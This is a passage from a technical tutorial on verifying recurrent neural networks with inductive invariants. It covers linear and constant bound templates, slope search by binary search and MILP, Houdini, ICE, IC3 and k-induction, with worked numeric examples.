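A linear bound can also fail when every weight is from 0 to 1 inclusive. Jacoby and colleagues illustrate layered networks with two stacked neurons and every weight equal to 1. The first neuron keeps a running total of the inputs, and the second keeps a running total of the first neuron's values. If every input is 3, they behave as follows.

| Step t | First neuron | Second neuron |
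|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 18 |
| 4 | 12 | 30 |
| 5 | 15 | 45 |

The second neuron reaches 3t(t+1)/2 at time t, which is quadratic, so no linear bound holds at every length. The goal is to prove that the output, a copy of the second neuron, stays below 60 for five steps. Jacoby and colleagues propose the bounds 3(t-1) for the first neuron's stored value and 9(t-1) for the second's. They justify the 9 by adding up the whole history, which gives 3t(t+1)/2. When t ≤ 5, this is at most 3t(5+1)/2 = 9t.

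The bound is true but not inductive. At t = 4, the two bounds permit stored values of 9 and 27. An input of 3 raises the first neuron to 12 and the second to 39, which is above the new limit of 36. The second neuron's stored value can be at most 18, but the step check does not use the history that rules out 27.

With a slope of α for the second neuron, its next value can be as large as α(t-1) + 3t, so the step check requires α ≥ 3t. For T = 5, α must be at least 12, or 15 if one also runs the check at t = 5. With a slope of 12, the second neuron can store 48 at step 5, and adding the first neuron's 15 gives 63, so the property check is SAT. A slope of 9 would have given 51, but it fails the step check. No slope passes both checks, even though the output never exceeds 45, so the example does not work as an inductive proof with this template. The method is still sound, because its step check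 would reject the proposed bound.

The spectral radius is exactly 1 for both a single accumulator and two stacked accumulators, but only the single accumulator has an inductive linear bound for all lengths. A spectral radius of 1 therefore does not determine whether such a bound exists, and one has to check the inequality H⁺α ≤ α directly. For the stacked pair, this inequality requires the sum of the two slopes to be at most the second slope, which is impossible when the first slope is 3.

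### All lengths or a stated horizon

How far a proof reaches depends on the range of t over which each of the two checks is UNSAT.

| Step check UNSAT | Property check UNSAT | What the proof covers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| For all t ≥ 1 | For all t ≥ 1 | Every length | Toy network's output is at most 3t |
| For all t ≥ 1 | Up to T | T steps; a longer horizon needs only a new property check | Toy network's output is below 16 for T = 5 |
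| Only up to T-1 | Up to T | T steps; a longer horizon may need new slopes | Neuron with w = 1.1 is below 51 for T = 6 |

In the last row, the slope of 5 allows a stored value of up to 25 at step 6, so the output is at most 1.1 × 25 + 3 = 30.5.

The counters in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* belong to the middle row. Their bound of one event per clock cycle holds forever, but it rules out an overflow only because the system has a maximum continuous operating time. A proof up to a fixed horizon is therefore enough for such a system. A controller without such a limit needs a proof that covers runs of every length, and Hosseini and colleagues note that verifying properties without a time limit is hard even for entirely linear recurrent models.

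Some verifiers require a finite range for every input, so they cannot run the step check when t is unbounded. For a single layer, the inequalities c ≤ α and H⁺α ≤ α replace this check and can be checked with matrix arithmetic alone. The property check needs a similar argument for large t.

If an input can raise a neuron above 0 at the first step, the template's bound on that neuron must have a positive slope, so it eventually passes any constant. The template therefore cannot prove a constant ceiling on that neuron at all lengths, even for the neuron with w = 0.5, which never exceeds 6.

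### What an added constant repairs

A small extension of the template solves that problem:

m_t ≤ α(t-1) + β.

The base case requires β ≥ 0, since the stored value starts at 0. For one neuron, the same algebra as before gives the condition

c ≤ α(1 + (1-w)(t-1)) + (1-w)β.

With w = 0.5 and c = 3, the choice α = 0 and β = 6 passes at every step. This gives an upper bound of 6 at all lengths, instead of one that reaches 300 at step 100. Rustenholz and colleagues include the same recurrence, f(n+1) = f(n)/2 + 3, among their examples, but start it at 4 instead of 0. The upper bound of 6 is inductive for that sequence too.

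Requiring both the old and new bounds, m_t ≤ 3(t-1) and m_t ≤ 6, gives a limit that is exact for the first two steps and constant from step 3. Rustenholz and colleagues represent functions this way, as a set of simple bounds that all hold at once. The extra bound adds a linear constraint and another step check, but the network in the query stays the same.

When w = 1, the term with β disappears and the slope must still be 3. When w = 1.1, the term is negative, so the constant β makes the condition harder to satisfy. Constants therefore help when a neuron's past values decay, but not when they accumulate or are amplified.

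Constant bounds help more when a neuron that forgets feeds one that accumulates. Suppose the first neuron has w = 0.5 and the second adds up the first one's values. Without a constant bound, the first neuron's bound is 3(t-1), and the second neuron's slope must be at least 3 + 1.5(t-1). No fixed slope works for all lengths, and a proof for T = 100 needs a slope of 150. With a constant bound of 6 on the first neuron, the second gains at most 6 per step, so a slope of 6 is enough for a proof that covers all lengths.

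For a whole layer, constant ceilings β are inductive when H⁺β + c ≤ β. If H⁺ has a spectral radius below 1, a large enough multiple of r satisfies this inequality, by the same fact about spectral radii. So whenever the spectral radius guarantees linear bounds for all lengths, it also guarantees constant ones, which are tighter in the long run. Growing bounds are needed when something in the network accumulates, or when H⁺ has a spectral radius above 1 and the proof covers only a fixed horizon.

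### What richer templates would cost

The stacked accumulators need a curve. With the first neuron still bounded by 3(t-1), the bound m_t ≤ 3t(t-1)/2 on the second is inductive at every length, because

3t(t-1)/2 + 3(t-1) + 3 = 3t(t+1)/2,

which is exactly the limit for the next step. At step 5 the output is then at most 30 + 15 = 45, and the property follows. Rustenholz and colleagues use the recurrence f(n) = f(n-1) + n to illustrate quadratic bounds, and the second accumulator's largest values are three times its solution.

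They then consider exponential bounds, which suit neurons that amplify their values. For w = 1.1 the exact bound is 30(1.1^(t-1) - 1), but their exponential templates use only whole-number bases to keep the calculations manageable. A base of 2 gives an inductive bound, 3(2^(t-1) - 1), but at step 20 it permits a stored value of about 1.6 million, while the true maximum is about 153. Their methods also work on recurrences written out as formulas, whereas for a trained layer a verifier still has to carry out the comparison.

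Jacoby and colleagues avoided quadratic bounds in 2020 because verifiers lacked support for them, but this is now a smaller obstacle. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extended branch-and-bound beyond ReLU networks to general nonlinear functions. Branch-and-bound splits a query into cases and computes simpler bounds for each one. The 2024 method uses linear bounds to choose which neuron to split and takes good splitting points from a precomputed table. It is part of alpha-beta-CROWN, so a user can now pose a step check with a quadratic bound directly. The check will probably need more splitting, since the verifier may have to divide the range of t as well as separate the modes of the ReLUs.

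For a short horizon, a user can avoid nonlinear constraints by running one query for each integer t, because even a quadratic bound is a constant once t is fixed. The bounds on the second accumulator's stored value are 0, 3, 9, 18 and 30 for steps 1 to 5, and four step checks confirm them. This still takes much less computation than unrolling, but the number of bounds to find grows with the horizon T, and the proof doesn't cover later steps.

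Templates that relate neurons to each other need more computation. *The Octagon Abstract Domain* uses constraints of the form ±x ± y ≤ c, whose memory use grows with the square of the number of variables and whose running time per operation grows with the cube. General linear constraints over all the variables, known as polyhedra, need resources that grow exponentially with the number of variables. A layer of eight neurons has 16 bounds in the linear template and would have 128 octagon constraints, each with its own step check. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* reduces the computation by dividing the variables into small groups and relating only those within a group.

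The same analyser handles a type of digital filter whose new value is aX - bY plus an input, where X and Y are its two previous values. The simpler analyses found no limit on X and Y. A suitable constraint of the form X² - aXY + bY² ≤ k is inductive when 0 < b < 1 and a² < 4b. In a neural network verifier, this constraint would add products of stored values to every query. The analyser's designers also had to find the constraint's form by studying typical filter programs by hand, and a trained layer follows no standard pattern of this kind.

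## Searching for bounds and repairing them when a check fails

For small networks, a little algebra gives the slopes that work. A tool for trained networks has to find them automatically, usually by guessing slopes, running the two checks and using the results to choose the next guess.

If the step check returns SAT, one step can carry a neuron past its upper bound, so Jacoby and colleagues weaken the bound by raising its slope. If the step check passes but the property check returns SAT, the bound allows stored values that lead to a violation, so they strengthen it by lowering the slope. For lower bounds, they lower the slope to weaken the bound and raise it to strengthen the bound.

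A useful slope must therefore be high enough to pass the step check and low enough to pass the property check. For the toy network with inputs in [-3, 3], suppose the claim is that the output stays below 16 for five steps. The step check passes when α ≥ 3 and the property check passes when 4α + 3 < 16, so any slope with 3 ≤ α < 3.25 gives a proof.

### Binary search for one neuron

For a single neuron, Jacoby and colleagues find the upper slope by repeatedly halving a range:

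1. Set lb = -M and ub = M, where M is a large constant.
2. If ub - lb is smaller than a chosen precision ε, stop and report failure.
3. Otherwise set α to the midpoint of lb and ub, which makes the candidate m_t ≤ α(t-1).
4. Run the step check. If it returns SAT, the bound is too tight, so set lb = α and go back to line 2.
5. If the step check returns UNSAT, run the property check. If that also returns UNSAT, stop, because the property is proved.
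6. If the property check returns SAT, the bound is too loose, so set ub = α and go back to line 2.

With M = 10, the search on the toy network takes five rounds.

| Round | Slope tried | Step check | Property check | Next range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | SAT | not run | 0 to 10 |
| 2 | 5 | UNSAT | SAT | 0 to 5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | SAT | not run | 2.5 to 5 |
| 4 | 3.75 | UNSAT | SAT | 2.5 to 3.75 |
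| 5 | 3.125 | UNSAT | UNSAT | proof found |

The slope 3.125 limits the stored value at step 5 to 12.5 and the output to 15.5. A tighter slope exists, but the search stops at the first one that works.

The precision ε matters when few slopes work. Here lb is always below 3 and ub is always at least 3.25, so they always differ by more than 0.25, and any ε up to 0.25 is safe. With ε = 2, the search would stop after round 4 and report failure.

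A claim with no slack is harder to prove. For example, the claim that the output is at most 15 is true, but only a slope of exactly 3 proves it. If the search starts from M = 10, its midpoints approach 3 but never equal it, so it fails at every precision. If it starts from M = 12, it tries 0, 6 and then 3, which proves the claim.

### The monotonicity behind the search

Halving the range makes sense only if each answer rules out everything on one side of the midpoint. The property check always meets this condition, because lowering an upper slope can only remove permitted states. If one slope passes, every smaller slope therefore passes too.

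The step check is less straightforward because α appears twice in it. Raising α makes the conclusion easier to satisfy, but it also enlarges the set of states from which the step may start. For a neuron h_t = ReLU(w h_(t-1) + x_t) with w ≥ 0 and inputs that can be positive, if one slope passes the check, the first effect outweighs the second as α increases further, so all larger slopes also pass.

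Raising the slope after a SAT answer can fail when the inputs are always negative. Let w = 2, let the inputs lie between -3 and -1, and let T = 5. The neuron starts at 0 and stays there, and a slope of 0 passes the step check. A slope of 10 fails because at t = 4 it permits a stored value of 30, which an input of -1 turns into 59, above the next limit of 40. Only slopes from 0 to 0.5 pass, so a search that started at 10 and raised the slope would move away from every solution. The search above avoids this because its range is symmetric around 0, which makes its first guess always 0.

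In *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) use binary search where monotonicity is easier to guarantee. Their tool, whiRL 2.0, verifies feed-forward controllers such as Aurora, which sets how fast a computer sends data over the Internet. Aurora should not cut its rate when network conditions are excellent, but earlier work had shown that it sometimes does. Amir and colleagues fix the input ranges that count as excellent and search for a limit on the size of the cut. Each query asks whether a single decision can cut the rate by at least a given amount. This amount appears only in the conclusion of the query, so if a cut of one size is impossible, every larger cut is too. Within a few seconds, the search finds the size at which the answer changes from yes to no.

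### One layer after another

When recurrent layers are stacked, the bound for a later layer depends on the bounds for the earlier ones. The layer-by-layer algorithm of Jacoby and colleagues handles networks with one recurrent neuron per layer. It gives every neuron a very loose upper slope and runs a step check on each, using the bounds already proved for earlier layers. It then alternates between two actions:

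- It runs the property check with all the current bounds, and stops with a proof if the answer is UNSAT.
- Otherwise it goes through the layers in order and tries the midpoint of each layer's remaining range. If the new slope passes the step check, it replaces the old one. If it fails, it becomes the bottom of the range.

The algorithm reports failure when every range is narrower than ε and the property check still returns SAT.

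Jacoby and colleagues set the loose starting slopes to M times the layer number, counting the input as layer 1, so with M = 10 the two stacked accumulators start with slopes of 20 and 30. At t = 3 these slopes allow stored values of 40 and 60. An input of 3 then raises the first neuron to 43 and the second to 103, but the second neuron's next limit is 90. The step check therefore returns SAT, and the algorithm stops before improving either slope. To avoid this, the second slope has to start much higher than the first, by a factor that grows with the horizon.

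Even with suitable starting slopes, the algorithm can reject a good slope too early. For the stacked accumulators with T = 5, a first slope of α_1 requires a second slope of at least 3α_1 + 3. If the output has to stay below 70, slopes of 3 and 12 are enough to prove it, because they limit the output to 63.

If the algorithm starts with slopes 9 and 30, which pass their step checks, it first tries 0 for both neurons, and both fail. It then tries 4.5 for the first neuron, which passes, and 15 for the second, which fails because a first slope of 4.5 requires a second slope of at least 16.5. The algorithm therefore never again tries a second slope of 15 or less, even though 12 becomes valid as the first slope falls toward 3. The best output bound it can approach is 75, and it reports failure.

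Finishing the first layer before starting on the second avoids this. A tighter bound on an earlier layer removes states from the later layer's step check, so it can only make that check easier to pass.

### Neurons that feed each other

No such order exists in general for neurons in the same layer, because each neuron's stored value can affect all the others. Jacoby and colleagues illustrate this with the two-neuron network from the previous section:

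h_A = ReLU(m_A + m_B - x), h_B = ReLU(-m_A + m_B + 2x), with inputs in [-3, 3] and T = 3.

They begin with upper slopes of 8 for A and 0 for B, and lower slopes of 0 for both. A's bound passes the step check under these assumptions, since 8(t-1) + 0 + 3 is at most 8t. B's bound fails because B can be positive. They raise B's upper slope to 2 and state that A's upper slope of 8 no longer works.

That last step doesn't follow from the arithmetic. With slopes of 8 and 2, the largest value A can take at t = 3 is 16 + 4 + 3 = 23, which is under the limit of 24, so A's bound passes at all three steps and first fails at t = 4. B's bound fails at the first step, where an input of 3 raises B to 6.

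Their general point is still correct, as a slope of 6 for B shows. With that slope, the bounds at t = 2 permit values up to 8 for A and 6 for B. An input of -3 then raises A to 17, above its limit of 16. Repairing B's bound has therefore broken A's, which now needs a slope of at least 9.

Slopes of 9 and 6 are enough for a three-step proof, but no fixed pair of slopes passes for all t, as the previous section showed. With 9 and 6, the property check limits the sum of neurons A and B to 33. Adding separate limits for the two neurons gives a looser limit of 51, because it ignores that a high stored value in A suppresses B.

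### Solving for all the slopes together

Jacoby and colleagues search for all the slopes of a layer at once with a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), to avoid repairing failed bounds one at a time. Its main variables are the upper and lower slopes of every neuron, and its constraints require every bound to still hold after one step from any state the bounds allow.

A MILP solver looks for a single assignment, whereas each bound must hold for every permitted input and stored value. Using the worst case removes this mismatch. A's next value is largest when both stored values are at their upper limits and the input is -3, so the requirement on A becomes

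α_A(t-1) + α_B(t-1) + 3 ≤ α_A t.

Because the slopes are unknown, the constraints are linear only if t is a known number, so Jacoby and colleagues write out a separate copy of them for every time step up to T. For the two-neuron network, the copies simplify as follows.

| Step t | Requirement on A | Requirement on B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | α_A ≥ 3 | α_B ≥ 6 |
| 2 | α_A ≥ α_B + 3 | α_B ≥ 6 |
| 3 | α_A ≥ 2α_B + 3 | α_B ≥ 6 |

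The objective is to minimize the sum of the upper slopes minus the sum of the lower slopes, which favors narrow ranges. With the first two steps, the solver returns 9 and 6. With all three steps, as in Jacoby and colleagues' formulation, it returns 15 and 6, which is looser than necessary for a three-step proof.

Upper bounds like these need no integer variables. A ReLU's output is at most αt exactly when its input is at most αt and αt is not negative, and both conditions are linear. Lower bounds do need integer variables, because a neuron's output is at least α_l t if either α_l is 0 or negative or the smallest possible input to its ReLU is at least α_l t. The "big-M" encoding uses a binary variable to select one of these conditions and a large constant to switch off the other.

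Copying the constraints for each step differs from unrolling because each copy describes one layer of the network and the copies share the same few slopes. Jacoby and colleagues found that solving the MILPs was never the slowest part of their experiments. If a user encodes only some of the steps, the resulting slopes might fail at a step the MILP left out. The verifier's step check would reveal this, and the user could then add the missing constraint. The step check also guards against rounding errors in the MILP solver, so the proof doesn't depend on the search being correct.

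### Can the answer be tightened?

If the slopes pass the step check but the property check returns SAT, Jacoby and colleagues run the MILP again with extra constraints that tighten every bound by at least a small amount ε. For example, a lower slope of 3 would have to become at least 3 + ε, and an upper slope of 7 at most 7 - ε.

This can help only if the first answer was not optimal. Suppose two sets of bounds both pass the step check. A state that satisfies both sets steps to a state that also satisfies both, so taking the tighter of the two bounds for each neuron gives another set that passes. A layer therefore has one set of slopes that is tightest for every neuron at once, and minimizing the objective finds it. Requiring anything tighter makes the MILP infeasible.

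Requiring *every* slope to tighten can rule out better bounds. If the solver had stopped early at slopes of 12 and 6 for the two-neuron network, the extra constraints would require a slope below 6 for B, which is impossible, even though slopes of 9 and 6 would be better. Requiring only the objective to improve would avoid this.

An infeasible MILP shows that no other slopes can prove the property with the same step checks, provided the encoding is exact and the solver had already found the optimum. The next move should then be to drop unneeded steps, as in the choice between 15 and 9 above, or to change the template. Raising k in k-induction is another option.

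### Changing one slope at a time

Jacoby and colleagues also describe a search without a MILP. It starts from arbitrary slopes and changes one slope at a time, weakening a bound after a failed step check and tightening one after a failed property check. It picks the slope and the size of the change by a rule of thumb or at random. They found that each change took less computation than solving a MILP, but the search usually needed more rounds.

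In the two-neuron network, such a search can waste a round by repairing the bounds in the wrong order. If both slopes start at 3, both bounds fail at t = 2, where A needs a slope of at least α_B + 3. If the search raises A's slope to 6 and then B's to 6, A's bound fails again and its slope has to rise to 9. If it raises B's slope first, it can raise A's directly to 9.

Changing the wrong neuron's bound can also make the failure worse. If A's bound fails, raising B's slope by 1 weakens a bound, as the rule prescribes, but also raises the slope that A needs by 1. The rule works for one neuron because there is only one slope to change, but with several neurons the search must identify which assumption caused the failure.

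### What a failed search leaves undecided

A search can fail to find a proof for quite different reasons. The three examples below each use the binary search or the layer-by-layer algorithm.

| Search | Is the property true? | Cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Toy network below 16, T = 6 | No, it reaches 18 | The property is false |
| Toy network at most 15, T = 5, M = 10 | Yes | The search never tries the slope 3 |
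| Stacked accumulators below 60, T = 5 | Yes | No linear slopes pass both checks |

All three searches return the same answer, "False", which here means only that the search found no proof.

Neither search uses any information from a counterexample beyond the solver's SAT result. A counterexample to induction gives a time step, stored values and an input that together break the bound. If the stored values are reachable, the bound is false and must be weakened. If they are unreachable, one can either weaken the bound to admit the next state or add a condition that excludes the stored values. The counterexample doesn't show whether the stored values are reachable.

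If the slope for the toy network is 2.5, the verifier may return t = 1, m = 0 and x = 3. This is a real first step, and it shows that the slope must be at least 3. But the verifier may instead return t = 4, m = 7.5 and x = 3, which gives h = 10.5 against a limit of 10. The smallest slope that admits this value is 10.5/4 = 2.625, which also fails. If the verifier keeps returning counterexamples at t = 4 with the largest permitted stored value, each repair closes only a quarter of the remaining gap to 3, so the search keeps approaching 3 without reaching it.

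For the amplifying neuron with w = 1.1 and T = 12, weakening the bound never works, as the previous section showed. A single counterexample can't distinguish this case from one where the slope is merely too small. That requires proving that every slope fails, which can be done with a MILP but not by listing failed guesses.

Running the network on sample inputs can settle some cases with little computation. Any hidden value h_t that occurs in a real run rules out all upper slopes below h_t/t. One run of the toy network with inputs of 3 rules out all upper slopes below 3, which would have avoided two of the five rounds in the first search. A sample run may also violate the property, which proves it false.

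### Solving for a template instead of guessing

The same search problem has long existed in program verification, where some methods make better use of failed checks and others avoid guessing altogether. *Linear Invariant Generation Using Non-Linear Constraint Solving*, by Colón, Sankaranarayanan and Sipma, treats the numbers in a template as unknowns and solves for all their valid values. It relies on Farkas' lemma. If a satisfiable set of linear inequalities implies another linear inequality, then adding them up with suitable non-negative multipliers proves it, possibly with some slack.

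For the toy network, the known inequalities are m ≤ α(t-1), x ≤ 3 and t ≥ 1, and the step check needs m + x ≤ αt. Adding the first two gives

m + x ≤ αt + (3 - α),

so the step check passes exactly when α ≥ 3. The method finds every valid slope in one calculation, with no rounds of guessing.

In general, the multipliers are also unknown. The constraints then multiply the candidate invariant's unknown coefficients by its unknown multiplier, which makes them non-linear. For bounds on single neurons in one layer, the network's weights fix the multipliers, so a MILP is enough. The weights don't fix the multipliers for a template that relates neurons, such as a·m_A + b·m_B ≤ α(t-1) with unknown a and b. Each combination of ReLU modes also needs its own multipliers, and a layer of eight neurons has 256 combinations.

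Colón and colleagues could solve for more than one inequality at a time only in the smallest systems. They suggested finding one inequality first, then assuming it while looking for the next. This suits the two-neuron network, where B's bound doesn't depend on A's upper slope, so one can find 6 for B and then 9 for A, but it doesn't suit neurons that each need the other's upper bound. Nearly two decades later, *Scalable Linear Invariant Generation with Farkas Lemma* (2022) still identified non-linear constraints and the number of combinations as the main bottleneck.

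### Removing bad candidates from a list

Houdini, a tool for Java programs, generates many candidate conditions from a program's text, assumes all of them, and has a checker test each one (Flanagan and Leino, 2000, *Houdini, an Annotation Assistant for ESC/Java*). It deletes those that fail and repeats the test, because a deleted condition may have supported others. The loop must end because the list is finite and each round shortens it. The remaining conditions form the largest subset whose members support one another. There is only one such largest subset because, as with the tightest slopes, combining two subsets that have this property gives another that has it.

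For the two-neuron network with T = 3, the method could start with slopes of 3, 6, 9 and 12 for A, and 3, 6 and 9 for B.

1. Assuming all seven bounds, the step check fails for slope 3 on A and slope 3 on B. Houdini's rule deletes both.
2. With 6 now the tightest slope for each neuron, slope 6 on A fails.
3. With 9 and 6 as the tightest slopes, all the remaining bounds pass.

The result, 9 and 6, matches the MILP's. The list could also include constant ceilings or bounds on the difference between two neurons, so the method isn't tied to one template. However, it can only keep bounds that are already on the list, and a longer list takes longer to check. On one 2,000-line Java program, the conditions Houdini kept reduced the checker's warnings from 252 to 41.

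### Learning from counterexamples

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a more general loop, counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). A learner proposes a candidate, a verifier tests it, and any counterexample becomes data for the next proposal. The candidate can be a neural network. In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024), the learner trains a controller together with a second network that certifies its safety. Marabou searches for violations, and training then adds several points near each one so that the networks don't fit only a single correction. *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) likewise represents an invariant as a network and checks it with a MILP. The first guess failed in every test system except the linear one, so the other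 systems needed the feedback.

*ICE* (Garg, Loding and colleagues, 2013) gives the learner the feedback it needs for induction: examples, counterexamples and implications. An example is a state that the invariant must include, such as one from a real run. A counterexample is a state that it must exclude, such as one that violates the property. An implication is a pair of states from a failed step check. If the invariant includes the first state, it must also include the second.

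The implication doesn't determine whether to exclude the first state or include the next one. On the toy network, the earlier ceiling of 15 fails because a hidden value of 14 after step 2 can lead to 17. The proof needs that ceiling, so the learner should exclude 14 at step 2, as the bound 3t does. But the slope 2.5 fails from the starting state, which every invariant must include, so the learner has to include the next state as well. Binary search would weaken the bound in both cases.

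### Blocking one state at a time

IC3 builds an invariant by excluding small sets of states one after another. It keeps a sequence of conditions called frames, where frame i includes every state reachable within i steps. When a frame contains a state that leads to a violation, IC3 checks whether any state in the previous frame can reach it in one step. If none can, IC3 adds a condition that blocks the state and preferably many similar ones. The search ends when two neighboring frames are the same, because no step can then leave that set.

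*Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to write the blocking conditions. Asking the model for a complete invariant was ineffective because one gap invalidates the whole answer, but blocking one state is a small task. Combining IC3 with the model produced proven invariants for all 29 test problems, including some that no competing tool solved.

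A recurrent network is harder to handle because its hidden values are real numbers. Blocking only the point m_A = 8, m_B = 6 leaves infinitely many nearby points unblocked, so each blocking condition has to cover a whole region. Finding a good region brings back the problem of choosing a template, although a condition relating two neurons would now be needed only where a check fails without it.

### Have these methods reached recurrent networks?

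As of December 2026, no published work appears to use Farkas-based template solving, Houdini, ICE or IC3 to find bounds on the hidden neurons of an RNN. In 2020, Jacoby and colleagues proposed trying counterexample-guided and learning-based methods. Zhou and Tripakis's method requires the user to supply the invariant for a feed-forward controller, and they left generating candidates automatically to future work.

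In related work, Lin and Hong split selected time steps into branches on which the ReLU is exactly linear. They choose the time steps with SHAP, a method for estimating how much each value contributes to a result. Splitting tightens a proof for a fixed sequence length, but it is not a search for an inductive invariant. Hosseini and colleagues propagate bounds through time and search for violations on finite paths.

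The closest match by name is a paper on the "property-directed verification of surrogate models" of recurrent networks, which Bollig cites in *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026). IC3 is also often called "property-directed", but that paper verifies a simpler model that stands in for the network, so it does not supply bounds on the network's own hidden neurons.

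## k-induction: assuming several past steps instead of one

When the step check fails, k-induction keeps the candidate invariant and changes the check, unlike the methods so far, which change the candidate. It assumes that the condition holds for k consecutive steps and then proves that it holds for the next one. An unreachable state can then break the proof only if a sequence of k-1 earlier states that all satisfy the condition leads to it, and many unreachable states have no such sequence.

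### The two checks and why they suffice

Let Start(s) mean that a run can begin in state s, let Step(s, s') mean that some permitted input takes the network from s to s', and let P(s) mean that s has the property to be proved. For an RNN, s is the hidden state, together with the step number if the property depends on time. The two checks are as follows.

- **Base case.** If Start(s_1) holds and steps link s_1 to s_2 and so on up to s_k, then P holds in all k states.
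- **Inductive step.** If steps link s_1, ..., s_(k+1) and P holds in the first k of them, then P(s_(k+1)) holds.

This is ordinary induction when k = 1. The two checks suffice for any k, which we can prove by contradiction. Suppose both pass but some run violates P, and let s_n be the first state in that run where P fails. The base case covers the first k states, so n is greater than k. The k states just before s_n all satisfy P because s_n is the first failure, and the run goes through them to s_n by consecutive transitions. The inductive step then implies that P holds at s_n, which is a contradiction.

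A SAT answer to the base case is a real violation, because the run begins in a real starting state. If the inductive step returns SAT, the result is inconclusive, and the usual response is to raise k. If both checks pass for k, they also pass for k+1, because the last k of the k+1 assumed states are already enough.

For an RNN, the inductive step is a query on k copies of the snapshot network connected in sequence, with free stored values entering the first copy. With k = 5, a layer of 16 neurons gives 80 ReLUs regardless of the horizon, while unrolling the same layer to 100 steps gives 1,600. The base case also requires unrolling, but only for a few steps.

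### A network that needs two steps

Consider two neurons a and b without inputs, where a prime marks the value after the next step:

a' = ReLU(2b), b' = ReLU(a/2).

Unlike the earlier networks, this one can start in any state with a in [0, 2] and b in [0, 1]. The claim is that a ≤ 2 at every step.

Ordinary induction fails to prove a ≤ 2 because the state a = 0, b = 5 satisfies this bound, yet the next value of a is 10. No run ever has b = 5, but the induction assumption doesn't exclude this state because it restricts only a.

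With k = 2 the proof goes through. Number the values by step, so that

a_3 = ReLU(2b_2) = ReLU(2 ReLU(a_1/2)) = ReLU(a_1).

After two steps, a returns to its earlier value, or to 0 if that value was negative, so assuming a_1 ≤ 2 gives a_3 ≤ 2. The base case holds because a_1 ≤ 2 at the start and a_2 = 2b_1 ≤ 2. The same argument proves c ≤ 12 for the loop that replaces c with 10 - c, since c also returns to its earlier value after two passes.

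Every k-induction proof contains an ordinary inductive invariant that the user doesn't have to supply. The invariant is that P holds now and in every state reachable within k-1 further steps. The base case shows that it holds at the start, and the inductive step shows that each step preserves it. In this example, the invariant is a ≤ 2 and 2b ≤ 2, which adds b ≤ 1 to the original property. A user who thought of adding b ≤ 1 could have used k = 1. With k-induction, the user doesn't have to guess this condition, but the query is larger.

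### Recovering a relation between neurons

The saving matters more when the missing condition relates two neurons, because the linear template can't express that at all. The two-neuron network from the earlier sections is a good test:

h_A = ReLU(m_A + m_B - x), h_B = ReLU(-m_A + m_B + 2x), with inputs in [-3, 3].

No pair of slopes works for it at every length, yet B never exceeds 15, and k = 2 proves this.

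With k = 1, the induction step fails at A = 0 and B = 15, where an input of 3 raises B to 21. Any other ceiling fails in the same way. For k = 2, let A and B be the nonnegative values in the first state, and let x be the first input. The new A is at least A + B - x. The new B is either 0, in which case it does not exceed the new A, or -A + B + 2x, in which case it exceeds the new A by at most 3x - 2A. The difference is therefore at most 9. The second step adds at most 2 × 3 = 6 to this difference, so B ends at 15 or less. The base case holds because B starts at 0 and is at most 6 after one step.

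The bound B ≤ 15 is exact, since B takes the values 6, 12 and 15 in the first three steps if every input is 3. The implicit invariant is B - A ≤ 9 together with B ≤ 15. The first part is an octagon constraint that a user would otherwise have to guess. The state A = 0, B = 15 satisfies the separate bounds on A and B, but no step from non-negative values leads to it.

This also repairs the linear bound on A. Since B is at most 15, A can rise by at most 15 + 3 = 18 per step, so h_A ≤ 18t holds at every length by ordinary induction.

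### Origins in hardware checking

k-induction comes from the verification of digital circuits, which have finitely many states. Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck (2000), in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*, described the method and its use with a SAT solver, a program that searches for an assignment that makes a Boolean formula true. According to Sheeran, in *SAT-based verification*, Stålmarck came up with the basic method while listening to a talk by Koen Claessen on inductive proofs of circuits.

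The experiments in the 2000 paper took place at the chip company Xilinx and checked whether an optimized circuit always produced the same output as a circuit built from its behavioral description. The paper counts induction depth from 0, so its depth 0 is k = 1 here.

| Circuit | k | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit up counter | 1 | 1.03 |
| 11-bit loadable counter | 1 | 2,938 |
| 11-bit counter, one pipeline stage | 3 | 46 |
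| 11-bit counter, two pipeline stages | 7 | 283 |
| 11-bit counter, three pipeline stages | 11 | 526 |
| 1,000-bit Johnson counter | 3 | 44 |

A pipeline stage delays the output, so a mismatch takes longer to show and the proof needs a longer chain. The method helps most with the Johnson counter, which cycles through 2,000 of its 2^1000 states. A search from the start would need about 2,000 steps to visit them all, while the induction needed only k = 3. A small k doesn't guarantee a fast proof, however, since the loadable counter took the longest of these six at k = 1.

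Plain k-induction can fail for every k, even on a tiny system. *Bounded Model Checking and Induction* (de Moura, Rueß and Sorea, 2003) gives an example in which an unreachable state can step to itself or to a bad state. For any k, a chain can stay in the unreachable state for k steps and then move to the bad state.

Sheeran and colleagues exclude such chains by requiring all states in a chain to be distinct. This is sound because a shortest violating run never visits a state twice; if it did, cutting out the loop would give a shorter violation. The requirement also makes the method complete for finite systems. If a system has N states, no chain of N+1 distinct states exists, so the inductive step returns UNSAT by k = N. This requires a constraint for every pair of states in the chain, so the number of constraints grows with the square of k.

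### Why distinct states do not help with real numbers

The hidden state of an RNN has infinitely many possible values, and a chain can keep moving without ever repeating itself. The following network has two neurons, both starting at 0:

o' = ReLU(o + h), h' = ReLU(h).

Both neurons in the network stay at 0, so o ≤ 1 is true at every length. But k-induction fails for every k, because the inductive step may begin with a small positive h that no run produces.

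| k | Value of h | Values of o along the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5, 1, 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 |

For any k, setting h = 1/k and starting o at 1/k gives k states that satisfy o ≤ 1, followed by one that doesn't. Since o rises at each step, the states all differ, so requiring distinct states doesn't rule out any of these chains.

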